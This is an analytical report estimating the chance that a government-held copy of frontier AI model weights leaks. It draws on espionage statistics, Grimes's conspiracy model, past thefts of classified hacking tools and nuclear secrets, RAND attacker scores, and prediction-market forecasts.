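
*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, using a database that the Defense Department's personnel security research centre has kept for decades. Most gave or offered secrets to a foreign government, while others leaked to the press or broke export laws. The main findings do not include a rate per cleared person, but other published figures allow a rough estimate.

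The number of cleared people is uncertain, because the government made no full count before 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives an official total of 4.9 million for that year and a GAO estimate of 3.2 million for 1993. The total reached 5.1 million in 2013, then fell to just over 4 million by late 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to secrets, of whom 2,949,756 had access. That was still the latest such report in August 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022). ClearanceJobs put the number eligible at about 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026.

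An average of 4 million clearances is a reasonable guess for 1990 to 2015, the most recent period Herbig covers. The rates below also assume that top secret clearances made up the same share of the total throughout as in 2019.

| People who began offending in 1990–2015 | Number | Assumed average cleared population | Offenders per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with or without a clearance | 67 | 4 million | 0.64 |
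| Known to hold a clearance | 37 | 4 million | 0.36 |
| Top secret clearance | 26 | 1.3 million | 0.77 |
| Secret clearance | 11 | 2.7 million | 0.16 |

People with top secret clearances were about five times as likely to offend as those with secret clearances. They may have had more worth selling, or investigators may have watched them more closely. The rate also varies over time, and 74 people began offending in the 1980s, more than in the following 26 years combined. Herbig links this surge to young enlisted men who wanted money and usually failed to get it.

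At the top secret rate, a group of 20 administrators would produce a spy about once in 65,000 years. The rate is almost certainly higher among people who look after a leading AI model, because most cleared people never handle anything that a foreign state would pay much for.

The leak rate was much higher on the CIA's DevLAN network, where one of about 100 users stole the archive. Even if the network had run for 20 years with that many users, the rate would be 500 per million users per year, about 650 times the top secret rate. But DevLAN is in the calculation only because it leaked, which biases this figure upwards. If there were ten such networks and the other nine had no leaks, the rate would be 50 per million. The right rate for people who can copy model weights is probably between 0.77 and 500 per million per year.

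### Grimes's model of how secrets come out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a group of a given size could keep a single secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. For a group of constant size, the model is:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, on purpose or by accident. The group's yearly rate of exposure is *φ*, and *L* is the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years. When *Np* is small, *φ* is approximately *Np*, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

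Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years, which gave a *p* of 4.09 in a million. He adopted this figure, the lowest of the three, to be generous to conspirators. The FBI case gave a figure 60 times higher.

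One of Grimes's examples is an imaginary cover-up of vaccine dangers by the 22,000 staff of the World Health Organization and the main US public health agency. For this case, *N* times *p* is 0.09, and *φ* is about 0.086 per year. The chance of exposure passes 50% after about eight years and 95% after almost 35 years.

The original paper miscalculated the odds for groups that shrink as their members die. It multiplied the group's current leak rate by all the time that had passed, as if the group had always been that small. The calculated chance that the secret had already come out could therefore fall over time, but an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again, as Robbins (2017) pointed out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the mistake by adding up the rate over the whole period. Results for groups of constant size,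 including the vaccine example, did not change. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected formula but kept the old value of *p*.

A more serious objection is that all three secrets used to estimate that value came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argued that nobody can know how many conspiracies have stayed hidden, so a sample of exposed ones may be badly biased. Suppose 1,000 people know each of 100 secrets, and five of the secrets come out after five years while the rest last for at least ten. The true leak rate is about 5 per million people per year, but Grimes's method, applied only to the five exposed secrets, would give about 150 per million.

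Another of Hagen's objections suggests instead that *p* is too low. Few of the NSA's 30,000 staff can have known about PRISM, and if only 300 did, *p* would be 100 times higher. Grimes accepted that using exposed cases might make *p* too high, but thought the generous head counts more than offset this. Nobody has measured either error, so we don't know how far they cancel out.

The model also measures exposure to the public, whereas a spy who copies AI weights wants nobody to find out, so the model's value of *p* is a poor guide to theft. The formula is more useful because it shows how much an agency could reduce insider risk by letting fewer people copy the file. Cutting the number from 200 to 20 would reduce that risk about tenfold, if the remaining 20 were no more tempted than the others and no more attractive to foreign recruiters.

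### Secrets that held, and from whom

Some large secrets have lasted. During the Second World War, about 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. The public did not learn the full story until 1974. By Grimes's formula, a group of that size had about a 31% chance of keeping a secret for the 29 years after the war, so Bletchley's success is only weak evidence against the formula.

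Britain hid from Germany and its own public that it had broken Enigma, but its ally the Soviet Union knew. The German forces investigated several times whether someone had broken Enigma, but they kept using it until the end of the war. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted German messages to Soviet intelligence.

The American project Venona is a clearer warning. US codebreakers began working on encrypted Soviet intelligence cables in 1943, and the government did not publish the results until 1995. But by the late 1940s, Moscow had learned about the project from William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, and from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer.

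The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from most Americans but not from the Soviet Union. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945, and most Americans first heard of the project when the US bombed Hiroshima that August. By then, Soviet intelligence had known about it for years. Its sources supplied some 10,000 pages of technical material, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design.

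At least four of these spies worked at Los Alamos. Even if the laboratory had employed 5,000 people for three years, a generous assumption, four spies would mean a rate of about 270 per million people per year, roughly 350 times the modern rate for people with top secret clearances. Wartime conditions explain part of the difference, because the Soviet Union was an ally, many scientists sympathised with it, and the project needed talent too urgently to be selective. But Los Alamos also held the secret that Moscow wanted most. A state that wanted a leading AI model as badly would probably try as hard to steal it, though it might find fewer sympathisers.

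These cases make it hard to correct the record by adding secrets that were kept. A historian could count the Manhattan Project as a secret kept until its owners revealed it, but someone estimating the risk of theft should count it as a leak. The CIA's Gold folder is also uncertain, because WikiLeaks apparently never had it but another thief might have copied it.

### How long thefts stay hidden

| Case | Time from theft to discovery | What exposed it |
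|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 | 321 days | WikiLeaks published the files |
| Snowden | About 11 months | Newspapers published documents |
| Shadow Brokers | Up to about 3½ years | The group published the tools |
| Storm-0558 | At least a month | A victim checked its logs |
| OPM background files | About nine months | An engineer noticed strange traffic |
| SolarWinds | About nine months | One victim investigated its own breach |
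| Trenchant | About 2½ years | The FBI told the company |
| Wen Ho Lee | About five years | The FBI was investigating a different suspicion |
| Harold Martin | More than 15 years | Investigators were looking for another leaker |

In the first three cases, the custodian may have learned of the loss only because someone published the material. The thefts by insiders who published nothing took years to find. The network intrusions were found sooner, perhaps because an intruder has to keep sending traffic that a defender might notice, whereas an insider who has carried a drive home leaves nothing more to detect.

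The Defense Department's other cases suggest that insiders normally go undetected for a long time. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking the department's material. Of the 79 whose period of activity could be determined, only 32 were active for two years or less before their arrest, and 11 were active for more than ten. These figures somewhat overstate the time before detection, because investigators sometimes watch suspects before arresting them.

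More encouragingly, Herbig found that 18% of those who began offending after 1989 went on for five years or more, down from 37% of those who began before 1980. Better detection may explain part of this fall, but the data also exaggerate it, because someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the most successful recent spies may still be at work. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer recruited by Cuba in 1983, was not publicly known as a spy until 2013.

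These delays can make the observed leak rate too low. Suppose leaks happen at a steady rate for ten years, and the custodian eventually discovers all of them, with the same chance of discovering each remaining leak every year. If the average lag is one year, the custodian will know about 90% of the leaks when the ten years end. If the average lag is five years, it will know about only 57%, so the true rate will be almost 1.8 times the observed one. Any leaks that are never discovered would make the true rate higher still.

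Outsiders can rarely check how many thefts went undiscovered, but Venona allowed a partial check because it decrypted the spies' own messages. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted about 350 people in the United States with secret ties to Soviet intelligence in the cables, and could identify only about half of them. Some of the others may have been minor contacts or people known under another name, and US counterintelligence was much weaker in the 1940s than it is now. Still, this is good evidence that a count of known spies can miss a large share, and doubling an observed rate of theft seems a modest correction.

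### Disclosures that make the count too high

Some counts of leaks have the opposite problem, because they include leaks that have little to do with theft. Officials often tell reporters classified facts to promote a policy or embarrass a rival. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in 2013 that the US government tolerates many of these leaks because it finds them useful. These leaks help explain why agencies seem unable to keep secrets. But an official could not pass on a trillion weights in a conversation with a journalist, and would gain nothing from doing so.

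Even the espionage figures include people who lost no secrets. The authorities caught 54 of Herbig's 209 offenders before they had passed anything on. Another 16 had no clearance and passed only unclassified information. The 209 include Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military equipment who offered to sell a fighter jet to a man he thought was buying for Iran. If cleared offenders since 1990 were caught before passing anything on as often as the rest, excluding failed attempts would lower their rate from 0.36 to about 0.26 per million.

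That change is small compared with the possible number of undiscovered thefts. Failed attempts are also useful evidence of how often people try. The bias is much larger for press leaks and trivial disclosures, so it is better to leave them out than to guess at a correction.

### Which past cases suit model weights best

Weights on a classified network are most comparable to stores of hacking tools and nuclear weapons software. Like weights, these are digital files that foreign states badly want and that a government or its contractor keeps on closed systems. The losses include Vault 7, the Shadow Brokers, Trenchant and Lee's tapes. A fair count would also include stores that apparently did not leak, such as the Gold folder and the weapons laboratories' files since 2006.

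John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. The keys deserve more attention than they usually get because, like weights, they are useful immediately and only a few people need to handle them. But Walker could photograph them, so his case is better evidence about vetting and trust than about getting a large file out of a building.

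Case counts from both groups need to be adjusted for the number of people who could copy the material. Jaros and colleagues could compare clearance level with the material taken for 23 people, and none had taken anything above their level. This supports counting only people with access. However, of the 62 offenders without a clearance in Herbig's study, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, so people without access can still play a part in leaks.

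The OPM, SolarWinds and Storm-0558 breaches are better comparisons for weights on an internet-connected system or in a vendor's cloud. Combining them with the closed-network cases would produce an average that fits neither kind of system.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks involved actual model weights, but they are a poor guide to how likely weights are to leak from a weapons laboratory with vetted staff. Teixeira's documents, PRISM and the exploits that Chinese groups captured in use are also poor comparisons, because either far more people could see the material or the owner exposed it by using it.

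The rate should apply to each store of weights per year, not to each model, because an agency will keep replacing old models with new ones. The Stanford News article *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* notes that events unlikely on any given day become likely over a long period. A store with a 2% chance of leaking each year has a 33% chance of leaking over 20 years.

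## Estimating the chance that a government copy would leak

One formula can turn annual leak rates into the chance of a leak over any period. A hazard rate is the expected number of leaks per year while a custodian holds the weights, so a rate of 0.05 means one leak every 20 years on average. Each of the four routes of escape has its own rate:

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄) × *t*)

Here *P* is the chance of at least one leak within *t* years. The rates *h*₁ to *h*₄ are for insiders, intrusions, supplier compromise and mishandling. The term exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The exponential keeps *P* below 100% however large *t* is.

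The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that the routes are independent. Neither assumption is quite true, since a scandal could turn several employees against their employer in the same year. If the rates are expected to change, the sum of each year's rates can replace the total rate multiplied by *t*.

The right value of *t* depends on whether the agency holds a single model or keeps installing new ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about six months, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, so *t* might be half a year or a year for a single model. The estimates here use five years because an agency that keeps installing new models always has something worth stealing.

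### A first figure from stolen hacking tools

Among government stores with well-documented losses, the NSA's and CIA's collections of hacking tools are the closest match to a copy of model weights. Two large thefts from them are known, the Shadow Brokers' and Vault 7. If each agency kept its collection for about 20 years, that is two thefts in 40 years of storage, or 0.05 a year. At that rate, the chance of a leak over five years is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 5), or about 22%. The 20-year figure is a rough guess, since neither agency has published a full history of its collection.

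Two thefts are a very small sample, and by chance there might have been one or four. A standard correction, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an event to the count. The rate becomes 2.5 divided by 40, or 0.0625 a year, and the five-year chance rises to about 27%. The same method gives a 90% range of 7% to 50%. That range reflects only chance variation in the number of thefts, not doubt about whether the two agencies are a fair comparison.

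The choice of comparison drives the answer. The table applies the same correction to other reference classes.

| Reference class | Known leaks | Years of storage | Corrected rate per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CIA hacking tools, large thefts only | 2 | 40 | 6.3% | 27% |
| The same stores, also counting what Martin and Pho took home | 4 | 40 | 11.3% | 43% |
| Ten stores of hacking tools (a guess at the number), including Trenchant's | 3 | 200 | 1.8% | 8% |
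| Three nuclear weapons laboratories since 1990 | 2 | 105 | 2.4% | 11% |
| The same laboratories since the end of 2006 | 0 | 60 | 0.8% | 4% |

The results differ about tenfold, and each row is defensible. The first two rows include only agencies known to have lost their tools, which raises the rate. The fourth row counts Wen Ho Lee's tapes and the flash drive that police found in 2006, but not the hard drives that went missing in 2000, which may never have left the laboratory. The last row is the most relevant to Los Alamos today, but it assumes the laboratories noticed any thefts. For a leading model at a weapons laboratory, the true rate is probably between those in the first and last rows.

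### Adjusting the rate

The hacking-tool figure is a useful starting point because the tools, like weights, were files that foreign states badly wanted. Most adjustments affect only some of the four routes, so we first divide the 2.5 events among them. Schulte was an insider, so his leak counts as one event for the insider route. Nobody has established how the Shadow Brokers' files got out, so we split that event equally among all four routes. We split the extra half event the same way.

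The factors in the next table are illustrative and are for an air-gapped site where about 20 people can copy the weights. The decimals are there only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Insider | Intrusion | Supplier | Mishandling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per year | 3.44% | 0.94% | 0.94% | 0.94% | 6.25% |
| Fewer people with raw access | × 0.3 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | |
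| Air gap | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | |
| Undetected thefts | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | |
| Higher priority for foreign states | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1 | |
| AI hacking tools | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1 | |
| Protections that suit a large file | × 0.5 | × 0.25 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | |
| Adjusted rate per year | 1.55% | 1.05% | 1.05% | 0.94% | 4.59% |

The adjusted rate gives a 21% chance of a leak over five years, not far below the unadjusted 27%. The chance over a single year is about 4.5%.

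**Raw access.** About 100 people used the CIA's DevLAN, so a site where 20 people can copy the weights should have about a fifth of the insider risk. The table uses a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.2 because those 20 would be administrators, who know how to hide what they have done and would be the first people a foreign recruiter approached. If an agency trained the model further and gave 300 engineers raw access, the factor would be about 3.

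**Air gap.** An air gap should not lower the rate further, because the rate already reflects that protection. DevLAN had an air gap, and the NSA presumably kept most of its tools on closed networks too. The rate should be higher for a connected system. The November 2026 breach of the CIA and ODNI's unclassified system apparently did not affect classified ones, according to *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Tripling the intrusion and supplier rates for a connected system seems reasonable, and RAND's expert scores roughly support it.

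**Undetected thefts.** A factor of 2 assumes one undiscovered theft for each known one, in line with the evidence from Venona.

Foreign states want American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from US models to train their own, probably with their government's knowledge. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as risks to China's infrastructure. The warning was about defence and isn't evidence of a plan to steal either model, but it shows that the head of the ministry is paying attention to them.

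The factor is only 1.5 because foreign states also badly wanted the NSA's and CIA's tools, and because they can copy a publicly available model through its answers, which is cheaper than stealing it. Copying does not work for a model that only a government can access, so the factor might need to be higher for such a model.

**AI hacking tools.** Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' analyses as evidence that state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations. The factor applies to intrusions and suppliers but not to insiders, who already have access to the file. It is fairly low here because a better hacking tool does not by itself get anyone across an air gap.

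**Protections for a large file.** These factors hold only if the site strictly caps outgoing data and controls portable drives. The cap should help more, because hardware can enforce it, whereas drive controls depend on people following rules every day. Los Alamos has not said whether it has either protection for o3.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters. The result before any change is 21%.

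| Change | Chance over five years |
|---|---|
| Start from the weapons laboratories' record since 2006 | 3% |
| Start from four known leaks at the NSA and CIA | 34% |
| No cap on outgoing data and no special control of drives | 49% |
| Raw access as wide as on DevLAN | 34% |
| No undetected thefts | 11% |
| Three undetected thefts for every known one | 37% |
| Foreign-priority factor of 3 | 34% |
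| AI factor of 3 | 28% |

The estimate depends most on the choice of reference class, and care with the other factors can't make up for a bad choice. Among the inputs that nobody can control, undetected thefts matter next most. Outsiders are unlikely to learn much more about either, because most of the missing facts are secret or unknown even to the agencies.

The 49% figure for a site without the special protections is probably too high, because it assumes a terabyte of weights is as easy to steal as a set of hacking tools. Even without a cap, the weights would take longer to send and the transfer would be easier to notice. The protections and the number of people with raw access are the inputs an agency can change. A developer negotiating with a laboratory could learn more about the risk by asking about these than by trying to forecast how fast AI hacking tools will improve.

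### Three ways of keeping the weights

The next table gives illustrative ranges for the chance of a leak under three arrangements. The ends of each range come from different assumptions about the evidence and the site, so they are not statistical confidence limits, and the true chance could lie outside them.

| Arrangement | Low end | High end | Rate per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
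| One air-gapped site | The weapons laboratories' record since 2006 | The adjusted hacking-tool rate, with raw access as wide as on DevLAN | 0.8% to 8.2% | 4% to 34% |
| A vendor-run government cloud | An isolated cloud: the low rate above, plus one percentage point a year for the vendor's failures | A connected cloud: the high rate above, with intrusion and supplier rates tripled | 1.8% to 12.4% | 9% to 46% |
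| Mirrors at four agencies | Four sites like the low case in the first row | Four sites like the high case in the first row | 2.1% to 20.5% | 10% to 64% |

For a single air-gapped site with few administrators, a 10% to 20% chance of a leak seems more plausible than either end of the range. The laboratories have a clean record, but some thefts may have gone unnoticed. The CIA's tools were accessible to far more people than a weights file should be.

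The range for a cloud is wide because "cloud" covers very different systems. A classified cloud with no internet connection may be almost as safe as a laboratory's own machine, although the vendor's staff and software add some risk. An internet-connected platform such as the Air Force's Cloud One, which hackers reportedly breached in 2026, is closer to the high end of the range.

The figures for mirrors assume that half of each site's risk comes from failures that would expose all four copies, such as a backdoor in software that every site uses. The total rate is then 2.5 times the rate for one site. If the sites shared no weaknesses, the total would be four times the rate for one site, and the five-year range would be 15% to 81%.

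Mirrors are unlikely to be equally secure, and the weakest one can account for most of the total risk. Teixeira's leak, for example, came from an Air National Guard base. If three agencies each had a 1% chance of a leak per year and a fourth had a 10% chance, the fourth would account for more than three-quarters of the risk. Closing that site would reduce the total risk more than improving the other three.

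### What a second copy adds

The chance that a government copy leaks is different from the risk it adds, because the model might also leak from its developer. Suppose the developer's copy has a 30% chance of leaking over some period and the government's has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither leaks is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 44%, which is 14 percentage points higher than it would be without the government copy.

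Shared weaknesses reduce the risk that the government copy adds. Suppose that the government copy has a 43% chance of leaking if the developer's copy leaks, perhaps because both use the same cloud company, but only a 10% chance if it does not. The government copy's overall chance of leaking is still 20%, but it now adds only 7 percentage points to the chance that at least one copy leaks. If the government copy would leak only when the developer's does, it adds nothing to that chance.

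The government copy could also add more than 14 points. A spy service that needs only one copy will look for the easiest one to steal and may stop after getting it. The two copies would then seldom both leak, and the government copy could add up to its full 20 points. But in that case, some of the thefts from the government might have been thefts from the developer if the government had held no copy, so the 30% figure would also need revising.

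The developer's security also matters. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a report that security assessments placed both companies below RAND's Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, and that a theft might go undetected.

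If the developer's copy had a 60% chance of leaking, an independent government copy with a 20% chance would raise the overall chance of a leak by only 8 percentage points. Poor security at AI companies therefore makes a government copy look less harmful, but only because the model is already likely to leak. If developers improve their security, the same government copy will account for a larger share of the risk.

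This calculation assumes the two copies are interchangeable. If the government version refuses fewer requests, or an agency has trained it on classified data, its leak would be a separate loss even if the developer's version had already leaked.

### RAND's scores for different attackers

Expert judgement provides a check that does not depend on counting past leaks. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people about weight security, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It then rated how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

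A score of 1 means that one operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores closest to the four routes of escape:

| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an insider or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
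| Getting into an air-gapped network digitally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attacking through a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an additional, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A standard state operation (OC4) has only a 20% to 40% chance of crossing an air gap, so tripling the network risks for a connected system seemed reasonable. A top-priority operation has a 60% to 80% chance, so an air gap would reduce the risk from one by less than half. The scores for additional copies are also relevant to mirrors, because both grades of state attacker would probably be able to exploit a less secure one.

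These scores look much worse than the historical estimates partly because they measure something different. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), plus whatever defence the attack was meant to defeat, such as an air gap. A well-run weapons laboratory should resist these attacks better than such a company.

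The scores also do not account for how often attackers try. RAND estimated that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. If each attempt at a complete theft had a 5% chance of success and a target faced ten independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the next, but a low chance per attempt can still add up to a high annual risk.

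RAND's experts agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones, and their views on air gaps and on recruiting insiders varied widely. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. But many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If that is right, doubling the historical rate to account for undetected thefts may not be enough.

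Some of the scores are also out of date. RAND marked seven kinds of attack that it thought could change very rapidly, including deceiving employees and guessing passwords. It did not mark finding unknown software flaws, but the Mythos tests that Finley reported suggest that RAND's scores for amateurs and lone professionals in that category are now too low.

### Published forecasts of weight theft

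Published forecasts concern theft from AI companies, and none appears to cover a government copy. The most detailed is Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean predicted that leading US companies would protect their weights at Level 2 until 2026 and then reach Level 3, and that China would steal the most advanced US model in early 2027. Dean also polled professionals anonymously at AI security workshops on whether a state would steal a leading US model before 2030, and reported strong consensus that current security was far from adequate.

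The date of the predicted theft has not arrived. If the assessments Mehta described are right, companies seem to have improved their security more slowly than Dean expected, which makes an early theft somewhat more likely. The forecast will be hard to judge even in 2027, because a state that succeeded would want to keep the theft secret. Dean expected the US government to discover it within a month, which seems optimistic given how long the CIA and Trenchant took to discover their losses.

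Dean also assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading US company's research secrets were leaking to a foreign state, rising to 1% in 2026. If the same shares applied to 20 administrators at a government site, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 10% to 18%. Dean based the 0.5% figure on the number of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. That figure is several times higher than a rate for the whole wartime staff of Los Alamos, mainly because the thousand are a much smaller group. Using the smaller group may be right for people who can copy a leading model, but a modern site vets its staff far more carefully than the wartime project did.

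Prediction markets and forecasting sites have more recent numbers, with less reasoning behind them. In May 2026 a play-money market on Manifold gave a 41% chance that Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would disclose a theft of its weights by hackers before 2027. That probability implied a rate of more than 0.8 announced thefts a year among the four companies, which is very hard to reconcile with their record. None of them appears to have announced such a theft by early December, so the question will probably resolve as No. That would be weak evidence about secret thefts, because the question resolves as Yes only if a company detects a theft and admits it.

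Forecasters were more sceptical about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to DW, one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased and more capable than the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, 14 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm by the end of the year that the models had taken OpenAI weights.

Questions about longer periods have attracted few forecasters. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether anyone would steal or leak a leading AI company's weights before 2030, but only six people made forecasts. A Manifold question from December 2025, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer before 2030?*, stood at 50% with about three traders, so the price may be little more than a default.

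In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), the median forecast of 57 forecasters was a 1% chance that OPT-175B, which Meta was sharing with approved researchers, would leak by the start of 2023. It did not leak, but LLaMA, which Meta offered to researchers in much the same way two months later, did.
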